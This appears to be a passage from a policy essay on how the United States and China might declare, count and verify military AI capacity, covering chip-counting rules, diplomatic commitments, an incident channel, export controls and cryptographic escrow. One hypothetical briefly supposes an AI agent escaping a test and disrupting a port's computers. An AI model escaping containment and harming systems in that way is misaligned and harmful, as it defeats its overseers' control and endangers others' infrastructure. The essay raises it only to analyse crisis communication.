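American military AI also depends heavily on private companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum reports that eight leading AI companies agreed in May to deploy their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. The two governments would therefore have to decide whose chips to count. The table uses invented figures for two countries.

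| Chips | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by the government | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Rented from companies for military work | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Used by companies for everything else | 9,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| **Total if the rule covers government chips only** | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| **Total if it covers all military work** | 550,000 | 350,000 |
| **Total if it covers the whole country** | 9,550,000 | 1,850,000 |

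Country A declares a sixth as many chips as Country B under the narrowest counting rule and five times as many under the widest. Both governments are telling the truth under every rule, but each will prefer a different one. The totals in New START also depended on the counting rule for bombers.

A rule based on control might work better than one based on ownership. The White House memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company can switch off, degrade or substantially change an AI system American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. The government largely controls a system supplied on those terms, whoever owns it. A state could declare such systems and leave out ordinary commercial services. China would need a matching rule for its own companies, and Washington might not believe that any large Chinese company was outside the state's control.

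Private ownership need not prevent a data exchange. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors monitored the gate of a privately owned missile plant at Magna, Utah. But that plant made missiles for the government, while a cloud company also has thousands of other customers, who may not want foreign officials to learn how much computing they buy.

The American government's authority over the industry may be growing. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards a more "custodial" stance, after a period when technology firms operated fairly freely. More oversight would help the government compile a declaration, although both directives also aim to speed up the adoption of AI.

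If the United States and China each declared a national total for computing capacity, Washington would learn more than Beijing. Analysts can already estimate much of the American industry's capacity from company disclosures and satellite images, while China's is harder to measure. China might want something in return, such as figures on American classified computing, which is the part Washington most wants to protect.

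### What governments have promised so far

The earliest broad commitment is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states promise to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry out these measures, but each government decides what is appropriate.

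In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and a report the following year set them out. The Assembly did not ask governments to disclose how much military AI they had.

Spain hosted the third international summit on military AI in A Coruña in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. The signatories agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, where this is consistent with national security.

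The two largest AI powers, the United States and China, have made more progress with each other. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers both in three sentences. The American version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name. Neither text mentions military AI in connection with the dialogue. The Chinese text says separately that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

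Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second.

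China's published account does not settle which version is right. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work.

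On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Of these initiatives, it comes closest to combining disclosure with checking, but the disclosure would cover only risks and incidents.

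| Commitment | What it asks states to share | Does it ask them to declare holdings? |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Appropriate information on how they apply its measures | No |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | Their views | No |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | How they oversee military AI, if security allows | No |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Views on risks and benefits | No |
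| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Warnings about AI incidents | No |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | Nothing, in the published accounts | No |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Risks and incidents | Not in the proposal |

### What would a declaration be for?

Each side needed New START's data to know whether the other was within the treaty's limits. Military AI has no such limits. A UN review conference on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva in November 2026 without settling whether governments would negotiate binding rules, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Most governments want the subject discussed. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a large majority for a General Assembly resolution, but such resolutions are not binding.

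Figures on chips would not help to check the understanding that Bessent described, because a defence ministry could leave humans out of decisions to attack whether it had a few thousand chips or a million. To check whether a person had approved a strike, a rival would need to see orders, software records or the rules that commanders follow. Few armed forces would show these to an enemy. A person who approved every target within two seconds might also comply with the understanding without exercising real judgement.

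Declarations could still be useful without a limit. If Washington overestimates China's military computing, it may spend more to stay ahead, and Beijing may do the same. A credible figure could prevent some of this, as inspections did by keeping the range of American estimates of Russian forces narrow. But China's true figure might alarm Washington, and a government that benefits from exaggerated fears of its strength has no reason to correct them.

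The incident channel serves a clearer purpose. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and disrupts computers at a Chinese port. If Washington says at once that this was an accident, Beijing is less likely to treat it as an attack. But the warning also reveals that the system failed. Beijing may not believe it without evidence, since a government could call a deliberate attack an accident, and the most convincing evidence would be internal records of what the agent did.

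The US and Chinese governments have not published the details the channel needs to work. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), they have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. START I, by comparison, specified what each side had to report and when. Without a definition of a serious incident, either side can stay silent and claim that nothing serious happened.

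### Two governments or the whole world?

A channel between two governments suits sensitive data better than a public report. If the United States published a list of its classified data centres, Russia, North Korea and any criminal group could learn their locations as easily as China could.

The politics also favour declaring to a small audience. Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the time of the Shenzhen summit, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). On 25 November a UN committee voted by only 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of AI. The United States and the European Union objected to it (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). That draft concerned non-military uses, so a UN register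 of military AI would probably face more opposition.

A closed channel has disadvantages too. Taiwan, Japan and India all have a stake in Chinese military AI but would learn nothing from a private exchange between Washington and Beijing. Citizens would not learn what their governments had built, a complaint Podvig made about New START. Secrecy from third countries also does not remove the main danger, because the rival receiving the information is the government most likely to use it in a war.

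The independent inspector that Coe and Vaynman suggest would reduce that danger, but it could not start work until the two governments agreed on a rule for it to check.

### Chips, tariffs and Taiwan

American officials tried to keep the AI incident channel separate from their other disputes with China. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent left chip export controls out of the discussion when he proposed the channel to Chinese officials in New York in September. Beijing accepted within the week.

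The arrangement has since survived a small test. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The two leaders still met and talked about AI, and Bessent said that competition would not affect their understanding on military uses. But analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could strain the wider relationship.

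A declaration of chips would be much harder to separate from export controls than a warning about an accident would be, because the declaration and the controls cover the same chips. If China listed the overseas data centres it rented, the US Commerce Department could use the list to cut off its access to them, but leaving them out would make the declaration incomplete. Washington could promise not to use the data to enforce its export laws, but Beijing could not check whether it had kept the promise.

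Disputes over Taiwan could also disrupt an exchange of military AI data. Xi raised Taiwan with Trump at the same meeting where AI safety came up. American arms sales to the island have already interrupted China's reporting to the UN Register and its nuclear talks with Washington. A chip registry would have to deal with Taiwan directly because TSMC is based there, and governments could dispute even the heading under which the factory was listed.

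### The case for starting small

Some researchers would begin with measures that reveal little. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) discusses sharing information about how states test military AI, and an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near one another. Miotto's proposal to draw on the Vienna Document also emphasises predictability. After the September summit, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argued for regular contact before an emergency forces the two governments to improvise.

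Bessent has offered some support for this approach. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could help them agree on how to define a serious failure, and later on how to count chips, much as the SALT II figures confirmed a shared way of counting missiles.

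The United States and the Soviet Union also began with accidents, agreeing in September 1971 to notify each other immediately of any that could lead to an unauthorised nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union did not sign a full count of its long-range weapons until almost eight years later. Two governments can evidently agree on warnings long before they are willing to exchange counts, though the sequence does not show that the first agreement led to the second.

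A government that wants to go further could give a rival a sealed declaration. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes one designed with North Korea's nuclear weapons in mind. The state writes an entry for each of its sites and adds a long random number to each. It then uses a standard calculation to turn each entry and its number into a short code, and hands over only the codes. The rival cannot work out an entry from its code. When the state later reveals an entry and its random number, the rival repeats the calculation. If the result matches the original code, the state has not changed the entry since making the declaration.

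The same method could cover data centres. Suppose a government seals entries for 40 sites, four of them false, and later opens four that its rival picks at random. The rival would have about a 36 percent chance of picking at least one false entry, and the other 36 sites would stay secret. The rival would still need a way to inspect the four sites, and it could not tell from the codes whether the government had left out a forty-first. The government would also have to submit new codes every few months because data centres replace their chips often.

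Sceptics can reply that a sealed declaration only postpones the exposure. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts that arms control will fail for military AI, because the technology is widely used and hard to tell from civilian AI. American policy also gives them some support. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

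The least sensitive facts are also the least informative about military strength. A government could declare these facts and keep its most important research hidden, as the Soviet Union did with Novichok. Its rival might then feel safer than it should.

That objection applies strongly to treating a partial declaration as proof of restraint, but less to accident warnings, which do not depend on knowing everything a rival has. The incident channel could last as long as the 1988 agreement on missile launch notices if the two governments define what counts as an incident and answer each other's messages.

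A government would also need an accurate list of its own systems before it could declare them. The Biden administration required national security agencies to inventory their high-impact uses of AI every year. The White House memorandum of June 2026 cancelled the directive behind that requirement and its associated guidance. It ordered a new policy with its own reporting requirements, and a classified annex.
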